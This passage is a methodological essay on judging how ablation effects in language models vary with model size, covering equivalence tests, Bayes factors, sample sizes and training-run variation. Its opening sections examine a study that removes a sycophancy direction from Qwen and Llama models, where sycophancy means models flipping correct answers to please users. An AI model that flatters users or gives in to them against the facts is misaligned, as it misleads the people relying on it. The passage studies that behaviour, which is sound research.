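A paired analysis would be better than guessing the correlation. For each question that both models first answered correctly, it would subtract the 1.5B model's change in flips from the 7B model's. It would then average these differences and resample the questions to get an interval. Comparing the models on the same questions would also remove the difference in question difficulty, though it would leave at most 97 questions. Aamir and Bin Adil have published their transcripts and grades, so others could do this without running the models again.

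The choice between absolute and relative change matters here too, because the baselines differ. The effect in Qwen2.5-7B is 2.3 times as large as in Qwen2.5-1.5B in percentage points, but about three times as large as a share of the original flips (27% against 9%). A rough calculation on the relative scale, treating the baselines as fixed, also gives an interval that includes no difference between the two models.

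Like accuracy, a flip rate depends only on which answer comes out ahead, so the same internal effect can prevent more flips in a model with more close cases. Even a clear difference in flip rates would therefore not necessarily mean that the direction matters more in one model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* deals with this by comparing questions on which the right answer has a similar lead.

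### Does a better probe predict a larger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil attribute their three results to the quality of the direction rather than to model size itself. They write in their abstract that "Probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance". A probe reads information from a model's activations, and its quality here is its AUROC. Removing the direction clearly changed behaviour only in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the highest AUROC.

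Three results can't establish that probe quality is related to causal effect. If the two were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would still show the largest reduction in flips one time in three. The other two results don't follow the predicted order, since flips fell by 2.1 points at an AUROC of 0.632 and rose by 1.4 points at 0.710. One can treat both changes as zero, but that again relies on whether each interval includes zero. The models also differ in size, family and baseline flip rate, any of which could explain the pattern as well as probe quality does.

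Qwen2.5-14B could help to separate the explanations because it is twice the size of Qwen2.5-7B but its probe has a lower AUROC. The effect should be larger in the 14B model if it grows with size, and smaller if it depends on probe quality. The registered plan required an ablation once the model passed, but the researchers deferred it under the plan's spending limit. They predict that the ablation will have no effect.

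Other studies give reasons to doubt that a direction's probe score says much about its causal role. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. With $\Delta\mu$ for the difference between the averages of two classes and $\Sigma_W$ for how the activations vary within each class, the directions are

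$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class, which usually makes a better probe. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between the class averages. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For both concepts in all three models, one direction detected the concept best and another changed behaviour most. Directions closer to the plain difference were better for steering.

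Aamir and Bin Adil use a plain difference, averaged over questions. Such a direction can have a low AUROC because activations vary widely along it for unrelated reasons, yet changing it can still affect behaviour. A direction can also separate cases well but steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the measure of steering success, while the average of several probes scored 0.530.

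A small ablation effect is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes on small models that keep track of a running state, such as how many brackets are open. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations and found that it was about as accurate as the original. This can happen, for example, if a model stores the same value in two coordinates, because removing one leaves the other intact. Performance may collapse or not change at all, depending on which coordinate the later layers read, but the information remains in both cases.

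Jiang therefore removed directions one after another, fitting a new probe each time. In a Pythia-160M model trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for 256 random directions. The weak result in Qwen2.5-1.5B could likewise mean that the information is spread over several directions. If larger and smaller models spread the information differently, removing one direction from each model removes a different share of it.

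There is also evidence that small models can depend on a single direction for sycophancy. *Belief Without Justification* reports that in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the dominant direction of a single feed-forward weight matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points. The measure differs because the models had to choose between fixed answers, according to Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. The intervention also differs because it changed weights rather than removing a direction fitted to conversations. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models below 7 billion parameters generally lack a direction that causally affects sycophancy.

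The important signal may be in a few attention heads rather than in the residual stream as a whole. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) detected sycophancy in several parts of a model, but steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every head and concluded that the heads held no signal beyond what the residual stream would predict. Such scans get harder to compare as models grow, because the best score among Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 heads is more likely to be high by chance than the best among Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336. Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels and recording the best head's score each time.

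### Measurement problems that can look like size effects

Reducing numerical precision changed about one grade in ten. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model in two 16-bit formats, the grades agreed with those from 32-bit arithmetic in 88.4% and 89.6% of conversations. Many of these changes may cancel out in the average, but the ablation effects are only a few points, so a comparison that runs only the large models at lower precision, as Wu and colleagues did, can mistake an effect of precision for one of size. Aamir and Bin Adil ran every model in 32-bit arithmetic, which is why they stopped at 14 billion parameters.

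The ablation software made one of the ablated models, Llama-3.1-8B, fall into repetition loops in 13% of conversations, compared with less than 1% under the software used for the other tests. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation (94 conversations each), so they shouldn't favour either condition. If the looping conversations could not respond to the ablation at all, an effect of −4.8 points would shrink to about −4.2, so the loops can't explain the rise of 1.4 points. However, the 7B-to-8B comparison is still between a model that worked normally and one that looped in 13% of conversations.

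Qwen2.5-0.5B had only 17 matched questions. Its AUROC of 0.678 is higher than those of the 1.5B and 3B models but below its own permutation threshold, which is high because scores from so few questions are noisy. The researchers call this model underpowered. Without it, the evidence that Qwen models below 7 billion parameters lack a usable direction comes from two models.

Counting withdrawn answers as giving in can also affect the results differently at different model sizes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips than distress did. Including withdrawals reversed that order, though the reversed difference was not significant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the order stayed the same. Most of the apparent withdrawals were not real. For instance, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, some models replied that they didn't have any friends.

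The Llama models are not independent tests of size, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training them to imitate the 8B and 70B models. The gradual rise in AUROC across the Llama models may partly reflect how much of the 8B model's internal structure survived the pruning.

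## What a finding of no size difference shows

In the sycophancy study, the interval for the difference between the two Qwen models included zero. People draw three different conclusions from a result like this. The weakest is that the study detected no difference. A stronger one is that any difference is smaller than some stated amount, and the strongest is that the capability works the same way in both models.

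The first conclusion needs only an interval that includes zero, which a small or noisy study will nearly always produce. The second needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter. The third needs experiments on the parts themselves, such as the path patching that Tigges and colleagues used on IOI circuits, because two networks can lose the same number of logits for different reasons. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example without ablations. Its language models used different methods to choose which feed-forward parts process each token, but the losses were equivalent to within 0.03 in all ten pairs of models.

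### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. An equivalence test therefore tests whether the difference lies within a range around zero. The method comes from drug research, where companies may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual version, which for a size contrast works like this:

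1. Before seeing the data, fix a margin $\delta$, the smallest contrast that would matter.
2. Estimate the contrast $\hat C$ and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% interval, $\hat C \pm 1.645 \times SE$.
4. If the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with an error rate of 5%. One rejects contrasts of $-\delta$ or lower and the other rejects contrasts of $\delta$ or higher:

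$$\frac{\hat C+\delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat C-\delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

Choosing the margin is the hard part. For back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, researchers use 9 mm because that is the change at which patients start to report feeling slightly better. There is no such convention for logits, so researchers have to choose a margin based on the purpose of the study. An engineer who wants to prune two models with the same recipe might care about a difference of 0.3 logits but not one of 0.1.

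The choice of margin can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, all ten pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but only five are with a margin of 0.02. Two training runs of one design with different seeds differed by 0.013, so a margin much below that would be hard to justify. A margin can also be too wide for the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points, which is also its threshold for a meaningful preference, and acknowledges that its equivalence result does not rule out a preference of that size.

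Some researchers instead report the tightest margin that their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by taking the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report similar bounds when they compare old and new versions of models that grade research proposals. They gave both versions the same background facts to see whether the gap between their scores would close. The gap narrowed by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, and the test excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Because this bound comes from the data, it doesn't establish equivalence by itself. Readers still have to decide whether a change of that size would matter.

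### A constructed example with three sizes

Suppose a researcher ablates matched heads in a small, a medium and a large model, and the average losses are 1.00, 1.04 and 0.97 logits. The researcher set an equivalence margin of 0.15 logits in advance. The table shows the results for two invented data sets with these averages. One has 2,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.03 for each difference between models, and the other has 80 prompts and a standard error of 0.15.

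| Contrast | Estimate | 90% interval, 2,000 prompts | 90% interval, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium minus small | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.29 |
| Large minus small | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.22 |
| Large minus medium | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.02 | −0.32 to 0.18 |

With 2,000 prompts, all three intervals lie inside the margin, so the data support equivalence. With 80 prompts, every interval includes zero but also extends beyond the margin, so the data are inconclusive. These data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of twice the margin.

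In the larger data set, the large and medium models also differ significantly, with a 95% interval for large minus medium of −0.13 to −0.01. This is consistent with the equivalence test, because a difference can be real but too small to matter, one of the four possible outcomes that Lakens lists. Someone who looked only for significant differences would conclude that the sizes differ, even though this data set has the better evidence that they are similar. With enough data, even a trivial effect is almost bound to produce an interval that excludes chance, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has more than 11,000 paired trials.

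All three sizes can be said to respond alike only if all three pairwise contrasts pass. The medium and large models could each be within 0.15 logits of the small one, but in opposite directions, and so differ from each other by almost 0.3.

The result also depends on an accurate standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error in the example were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the interval for the large model minus the medium one would run from −0.17 to 0.03, and that pair would no longer pass.

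### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) recommends the convention that a value above 3 is substantial evidence for a difference and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. A value in between means the data can't distinguish the two hypotheses well.

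To calculate a Bayes factor, one has to specify what the hypothesis of a difference predicts. If it predicts contrasts that follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the Bayes factor is

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{SE^2}{SE^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left[\frac{\hat C^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{SE^2}-\frac{1}{SE^2+\tau^2}\right)\right]$$

If a theory predicts that size contrasts are typically around 0.3 logits, then $\tau = 0.3$. For the large model minus the small one, the Bayes factor $B$ is 0.16 with 2,000 prompts, which favours no difference, and 0.45 with 80 prompts, which is inconclusive. The Bayes factor and the equivalence test agree here, but they don't always. For the large model minus the medium one, the equivalence test shows that the contrast is small, but the larger data set gives a Bayes factor of 1.5, which leaves it unclear whether the contrast is exactly zero.

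A vague theory makes the evidence for no size difference look stronger than it is. With $\tau = 3$, the 80 prompts give a Bayes factor of 0.05 for the large model minus the small one. This looks like strong evidence of no difference mostly because the data are a poor fit to a theory that predicts contrasts of several logits. With $\tau = 0.1$, even the 2,000 prompts give an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.45. A Bayes factor for a null size difference is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\tau$ and a reason for choosing it.

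Bayes factors, unlike p-values, can distinguish strong evidence for no effect from weak evidence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 published null results. All of them favoured no effect, but the Bayes factors ranged from 2.42 to 560.9, and the p-values did not predict which results were strong evidence.

### How many prompts a size contrast needs

Suppose the ablation effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of two models. With $n$ prompts, the average effect in one model has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If each model gets its own $n$ prompts, the variances add, and the contrast has a standard error of

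$$SE(\hat C) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the contrast is $\sqrt2$ times that of either effect, so estimating the contrast as precisely as either effect takes twice as many prompts per model. The contrast is also usually smaller than the effects. If it is half as large, its standard error must be halved too, which multiplies the number of prompts by another four. The researcher then needs eight times as many prompts in each of two models, or 16 times as many in total as for one effect in one model.

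*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) also arrives at a factor of 16, using a slightly different comparison. It compares the difference between two groups' effects with the average effect over both groups. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does detect one, its estimate is on average more than three times too large. However, the factor of 16 assumes a difference half the size of the average effect. If the treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, the difference is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the average effect.

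Using the same prompts in both models helps. With equal variation in the two models, the paired formula from Miller reduces to

$$SE(\hat C) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

When the estimates of two effects have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them is as precise as a single estimate. Pairing can therefore prevent the loss of precision that comes from subtracting one estimate from another, but the difference may still be much smaller than the effects themselves.

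To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models on a single prompt. In the constructed example $\sigma_C$ is about 1.34 logits, so the study would need 40 prompts to detect a contrast of 0.6, 157 for 0.3, 628 for 0.15 and about 2,500 for 0.075. Every halving of the difference quadruples the number. With a similar formula, Miller estimates that it takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models.

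Equivalence tests need somewhat more prompts. In the example, a test with a margin of 0.15 needs about 685 prompts for an 80% chance of passing if the true contrast is zero. If the true contrast is 0.07, it needs about 1,740, because the true contrast is closer to the margin and the interval must be narrower to stay within it.

For measures that rely on generated answers, such as whether a model gives in to a user, sampling several answers per question also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeated sampling doesn't help with logit differences, which have no sampling noise. By these standards, the Qwen comparison was far too small to support equivalence. It would have needed a margin of more than 7.2 points, but the ablation changed the 7B model's flip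 rate by only 4.8 points.

### How a real difference can disappear

More prompts make a null more precise, but a precise null can still hide a difference between the models.

A finding of no size difference may only mean that the measure had no room to change. In a ceiling effect, two models answer nearly all questions correctly, say 99%, and by wide margins, so an ablation can weaken one much more than the other without changing either score. In a floor effect, the ablation is so severe that both models drop to chance, even if a tenth of the damage would have been enough for one of them. Equivalence tests don't solve this problem, because scores that barely vary produce very narrow intervals, which make the tests easy to pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies such tests to all 28 pairs among eight models that score at the ceiling. Passing would show that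 the models are alike on those questions, but they might still differ on harder ones.

A measure can also stay almost constant at a value between the ends of its scale. Mistral-Small 3.2, one of the models Zhang and Yang tested, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. An ablation that damaged its reading of the proposals might leave the scores almost unchanged. Measuring logits and trying several strengths of ablation would reveal many of these problems.

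An ablation can have similar measured effects on a small and a large model even if it damages one more than the other, because models can compensate for the damage, as in the Pythia models that recovered nearly everything they lost. The effects can also be similar when one model compensates better than the other, if the ablation removes more support for the answer from that model.

Whether an ablation's effect differs with model size can depend on how the effect is measured. Suppose an ablation lowers a small model's logit difference from 1.0 to 0.5 and a large model's from 4.0 to 1.9. The drop in logit difference is about four times as large in the large model, but if there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one falls by 11 percentage points in both models.

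Finally, opposite differences can cancel in an average. When Zhang and Yang compared Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 on 220 proposals, the newer version was stricter by 0.11 standard deviations on average, with an interval that included zero. Which version was stricter depended on the quality of the proposals. The newer version replaced 39% of the proposals in the older version's top 30%, though some of that turnover must be noise, because each model's scores vary a little from run to run. An ablation study could likewise find no average difference between model sizes if the large model lost more than the small one on one type of prompt and less on another.

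A finding of no size difference is more convincing when the study includes controls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that compares two samples from the same model, where there can't be a true difference, and also includes cases with a known effect. In an ablation study, a researcher could create a known difference by halving the dose in one model. If the measure doesn't detect that difference, it could also miss one caused by size.

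### How similar mechanisms can look different

The measurement scale can also create a difference. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research. Two experimental conditions have the same effect on the strength of a memory, whether people learned the material well or badly, but different effects on the probability of recall, because probability doesn't rise in proportion to strength. Similarly, an ablation that removes 2 logits lowers the probability of the right answer from 98% to 88% in a model that starts at 4.0, and from 73% to 27% in a model that starts at 1.0, even though the ablated part may do the same job in both.

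Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn psychologists against reading much into differences that a change of scale can remove. A difference is safer to interpret when an ablation lowers one model's average score and raises the other's, because no conversion of those averages that keeps them in order can make the two effects equal.

Selecting heads by scanning all of them, as the sycophancy study does, can favour the larger model because it has more heads to choose from. If the scores are pure noise, the best of Pythia-1B's 128 heads will score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of Pythia-12B's 1,440 heads about 3.3. Ranking the heads on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another removes this advantage.

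The wording of the prompt can also cause a difference between models. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased their instructions to Mistral-Small 3.2, the spread of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same paraphrase had no effect on the previous version. A researcher who tested only one wording would have attributed the whole gap between the versions to the models. Larger and smaller models may also work best with different wordings, and an ablation study with a single template can't separate this from a difference in how they do the task.

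### The same failure in different places

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, July 2026) compared models of 25 million and 930 million parameters, and shows that similar averages can hide large differences between models. The study varied the training data and the prompts instead of ablating parts of the models, but average ablation effects could hide differences in the same way.

The models learned about artificial worlds, each a set of numerical variables that influence one another. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden third variable makes X and Y negatively correlated in ordinary observations. The prompt contained some of these observations and records of experiments in which X had a fixed value. From these, the model predicted Y for five settings of X, and Xun fitted a line to the predictions. A slope below −0.05 counts as a reversal, because the model has followed the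 misleading correlation. With a single draw of evidence, even a perfect reader of the experimental records would get the direction wrong in 26% of worlds. Xun therefore averaged over eight draws, which reduces that figure to 9%.

| Outcome | 25M model | 930M model |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 18 | 12 |
| Nearly flat | 13 | 18 |
| Reversed | 19 | 14 |
| Unreadable answers | 0 | 6 |

Among models that saw both observations and experimental records, the smaller one reversed 38% of the worlds and the larger one reversed 32% of the 44 for which it gave readable answers. Among models trained and tested with experimental records alone, the smaller one reversed four of the 50 worlds and the larger one reversed three. At both sizes, therefore, models that also see observations are misled much more often.

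But the two models fail in different worlds. Of the 19 worlds that the smaller model reversed, the larger one reversed six, which is about as many as one would expect by chance. It got the direction right or nearly flat in 11, gave unreadable answers in two, and reversed eight others. Across the 44 worlds, the rank correlation between the two models' slopes was 0.08. Between two 25M models with different training seeds, the correlation was 0.87, and 15 of the 19 reversals recurred. (The 0.87 is an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

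Even the reversal rate may have changed. Xun tested whether more worlds left the reversed group than joined it and detected no change (P = 0.65), but the 90% interval for the change in the rate, calculated from the published counts, runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 9.

The turnover might not be an effect of size either. The larger model trained at half the learning rate. Its slopes were also two to four times smaller relative to the true effects, which puts more worlds near the threshold and lets noise reorder them more easily. Xun argues that this shrinkage can't explain the turnover, because strong reversals in the small model were no more likely to survive than weak ones, but noise could produce that pattern too. Most importantly, Xun reports no second seed at 930 million parameters. If two models of that size disagreed just as much, the low correlation would show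 that results are unstable at that size, not that size changes which worlds mislead a model.

Researchers could easily run the same check in an ablation study. They would correlate the effects on individual prompts between the two model sizes, then do the same between two seeds of one size. A low correlation between sizes is evidence of a size difference only if the correlation between seeds is high.

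### What a precise null supports

If the interval is narrow, the ablation doses match and scores are not near the measure's floor or ceiling, a finding of no size difference supports the claim that the ablation effects differ by less than the margin on that measure. The claim covers only the tested models and prompts like those in the study. It is enough to reject a theory that predicts a larger difference, and it may be enough for an engineer deciding whether those models can tolerate the same ablation.

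The confidence interval usually reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) instead uses ten models as the sample, and tests whether two kinds of probe are equivalent within a margin of 0.03. Such a test can support a claim about other similar models, but not about models far outside the tested range.

A finding of no size difference also doesn't extend to untested sizes, even those between the tested ones. Gupta and colleagues' matched ablations changed the outputs of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B by almost the same amount. Testing only those two models would have missed the larger gain in Pythia-1B, which lies between them in size, and the clear harm in Pythia-2.8B, the next size up.

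## What a few models can show about scaling

A trend has the same limits as a null result. A researcher who reports that an ablation effect grows with scale is generalizing to untested models, usually from results on three to six models.

### Why more prompts don't help

A claim about scaling compares models of different sizes, so the sample size is the number of models. With ten thousand prompts, researchers can measure very precisely how three models behave, but the sample size is still three. Treating each prompt as a separate case would be what ecologists call pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases.

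Suppose that training runs of the same size differ in their true ablation effects with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and that the effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ runs and $n$ separate prompts for each, the average effect at that size has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

If $\sigma_v$ is 0.27 logits and $\sigma$ is 1, one run with 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.29. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.27, because the first term doesn't depend on $n$. Five runs with 100 prompts each lower it to 0.13.

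*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measures the share of variation in human judgements of relatedness that the models' internal representations explain. Ablating the heads that attend to the disambiguating word lowered this share about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. For zero ablation, the estimated drops were 0.03 (standard error 0.001) in the smaller model and 0.001 (standard error 0.0002) in the larger one. This contrast is easy to overinterpret because it involves only two sizes.

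Those standard errors come from comparing many training snapshots of one run at each size, so they show that the effect is consistent over that run's training but not how much it would vary between runs. The researchers also ablated one or two of 24 heads in the small model but six of 384 in the larger one. Rivière and Trott suggest the sixteenfold difference in the number of heads as a possible explanation, and they don't assume that one model represents every other model of its design.

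The usual test for a trend correlates the effect with the logarithm of model size. For $n$ models with correlation $r$, it calculates

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares the result with a threshold that is much higher for small samples. The table shows how strong a correlation must be to pass at the 5% level.

| Models | Correlation needed | A comparison with that many models |
|---|---|---|
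| 3 | 0.997 | Each family in Venkatesh's head ablations |
| 5 | 0.88 | The first-block replacement in *Copying Before Suppression* |
| 6 | 0.81 | The matched ablations of Gupta and colleagues |
| 17 | 0.48 | The language ablations of Wu and colleagues |

With three models, even a perfectly ordered result is weak evidence that size matters. If size had no effect, three values would still rise or fall steadily one time in three, compared with one time in 60 for five values.

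A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty better than a pass-or-fail significance test. The standard approximation converts $r$ to $z = \tanh^{-1}(r)$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts back. Tigges and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the size of the IOI circuit. The interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 if they used six model sizes, and from −0.44 to 0.98 if they used five, which seems more likely. The data are therefore compatible with both an almost perfect positive correlation and a moderate negative one. For Greater-Than, where the correlation is 0.9, the interval with five sizes runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

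Some small samples are enough to show a trend with model size. In the matched ablations of Gupta and colleagues, the share of the damage that reaches the output correlates with log size at 0.89 across six models, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.99. This is reasonable evidence of an upward trend within Pythia, but weak evidence about the trend's shape.

Estimates from larger samples can also be very uncertain. The correlation of 0.04 in the 17-model audit has a confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.51, which is probably too narrow because models from the same family are not independent. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 independent models, more than any single family contains.

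### One replacement in five sizes of Pythia

*Copying Before Suppression* is a good test case because it makes the same replacement in five models and reports every value. Early in training, Pythia models for a time get IOI wrong more often than right. On the prompt about Mary and John, they give a higher probability to "John", the name that occurs twice. Accuracy falls as low as 32% in Pythia-160M, 29% in 410M and 36% in 1B, and later rises to nearly 100%.

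The researchers took a snapshot of each model at its lowest point, ran it on a matched prompt in which no name occurs twice, and recorded the output of the first feed-forward block. They then ran the original prompt with the recorded output in place of the block's own. If the block normally passes on information about the repetition, and the immature model misuses it, the replacement should help. A positive change in this table is an improvement.

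| Pythia model | Layers | Logit difference before | Change | 95% interval over prompts | Change as a share of the wrong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | −2.327 | 1.808 | 1.694 to 1.926 | 78% |
| 160M | 12 | −0.757 | 0.769 | 0.687 to 0.854 | 102% |
| 410M | 24 | −0.616 | 0.149 | 0.101 to 0.198 | 24% |
| 1B | 16 | −0.651 | 0.493 | 0.449 to 0.539 | 76% |
| 1.4B | 24 | −0.517 | 0.371 | 0.338 to 0.406 | 72% |

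The replacement helps at every size, and all five intervals lie well above zero. This is fairly strong evidence about the direction of the effect, because if each model had an even chance of going either way, all five would agree only one time in 16.

The trend in the size of the effect, however, depends on which models are tested. A researcher who tested only the 70M, 160M and 410M models would have seen the effect fall steeply, from 1.81 to 0.77 to 0.15. Someone who tested only the 410M, 1B and 1.4B models would have seen it more than double and then dip slightly. Of the ten possible sets of three models, five show a steady fall, four show a fall followed by a rise, and one shows a rise followed by a fall.

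One of these sets, 70M, 1B and 1.4B, passes the significance test. Its correlation with log size is −0.9997, and the test requires a magnitude of 0.997. A line through those three points predicts changes of 1.40 logits for Pythia-160M and 0.95 for Pythia-410M, but the actual changes are 0.77 and 0.15.

Across all five models, the correlation is about −0.80, which falls short of the magnitude of 0.88 needed for significance at the 5% level. Much of the correlation comes from the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Without it, the correlation is about −0.47, and the threshold for four models is 0.95.

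Dividing each effect by the model's baseline preference for the wrong name changes the results again. Pythia-70M has by far the strongest baseline preference, so it has the most room to improve. The replacement removes 78% of the preference in Pythia-70M, slightly more than all of it in Pythia-160M, and about three quarters of it in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B. Measured this way, the effect's correlation with log size is only −0.25, and the main pattern is that Pythia-410M responds much less than the others. Its effect is a twelfth of Pythia-70M's in logits and just under a third of Pythia-70M's as a share of the baseline.

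The researchers note that the effect is much smaller at 410 million parameters, and say they keep this irregularity "rather than presenting the result as a uniform scaling law". The larger Pythia models can't extend the series because the researchers tested them with other interventions. At 2.8 billion parameters, for instance, they edited the prompt, and at 6.9 and 12 billion they replaced the residual stream at the second "John". They warn against comparing the sizes of effects across these experiments.

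### How much two runs of one size can differ

The replacement's effect differs by 0.34 logits between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, about ten times the standard error calculated from their prompt intervals. This shows that the effect differs between the two released models. To tell whether it generally differs between models of those sizes, we also need to know how much it varies from one training run to the next.

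A hint comes from the same paper, where the researchers made the same replacement in two GPT-2 Small models, trained separately by a group at Stanford, at step 1,500 of training. The logit difference rose by 1.12 in one and 1.47 in the other. The 0.35-logit gap between these two runs of the same design is as large as the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

Another experiment in the paper shows that changing the run can reverse a trend. At each model's lowest point, the researchers selected a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repetition. The gain was 0.80 logits in the released Pythia-160M, 0.29 in 410M and 0.38 in 1B, which looks like a decline with size. They also had a second 160M model with the same architecture, trained separately, and its gain was 0.18. With that model in place of the released one, the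 effect rises at every step. (The comparison between the two 160M models isn't perfectly clean, because the set contained 21 heads in one and 12 in the other, and more frequent snapshots located the second model's lowest point more precisely.)

*PolyPythias* (2025) provides a larger set of repeated runs. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and finds that language modelling is largely stable from run to run, with some exceptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also offers versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their initial weights and keep the same data order, so researchers can study the two sources of variation separately.

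*Copying Before Suppression* includes nine of these 160M runs. All nine fall below chance on IOI early in training, with their lowest accuracy between 15% and 36%. The phase therefore appears reliably in models of that size, though its strength varies more. Editing the prompt so that no name occurred twice improved the logit difference by 0.58 in one run and 1.51 in another, with an average of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

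If the first-block replacement varies between runs as much as this prompt edit does, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.38 logits, and differences of up to roughly 0.75 logits would be unremarkable. By that standard, Pythia-70M stands out from the other four models in the table, but the differences among those four could all be due to the choice of run. This is only a rough guide because the standard deviation comes from a different intervention at one model size. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the first-block replacement.

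The location of a component can also vary between training runs of the same model. Rivière and Trott repeated part of their analysis on nine other runs of Pythia-14M. Performance improved at similar points in training in all of them, but the head that attends most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. They did not repeat the ablations on these runs, so the thirtyfold contrast still comes from one run per size.

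### When some runs never learn the task

Run-to-run variation is most troublesome when a capability is present in some runs and absent in others. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in ten runs at each of the five *PolyPythias* sizes in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They counted a run as successful if the right token was its top prediction at the end of training, then searched the snapshots for the first one where this was the case.

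All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some never did. Successful runs learned the task at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Performance usually improved abruptly, at the same time as certain heads changed where they attend. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserting them into the snapshot from just before it. Each task in the main analysis consists of a single prompt, but they report the same pattern of results with larger sets of prompts.

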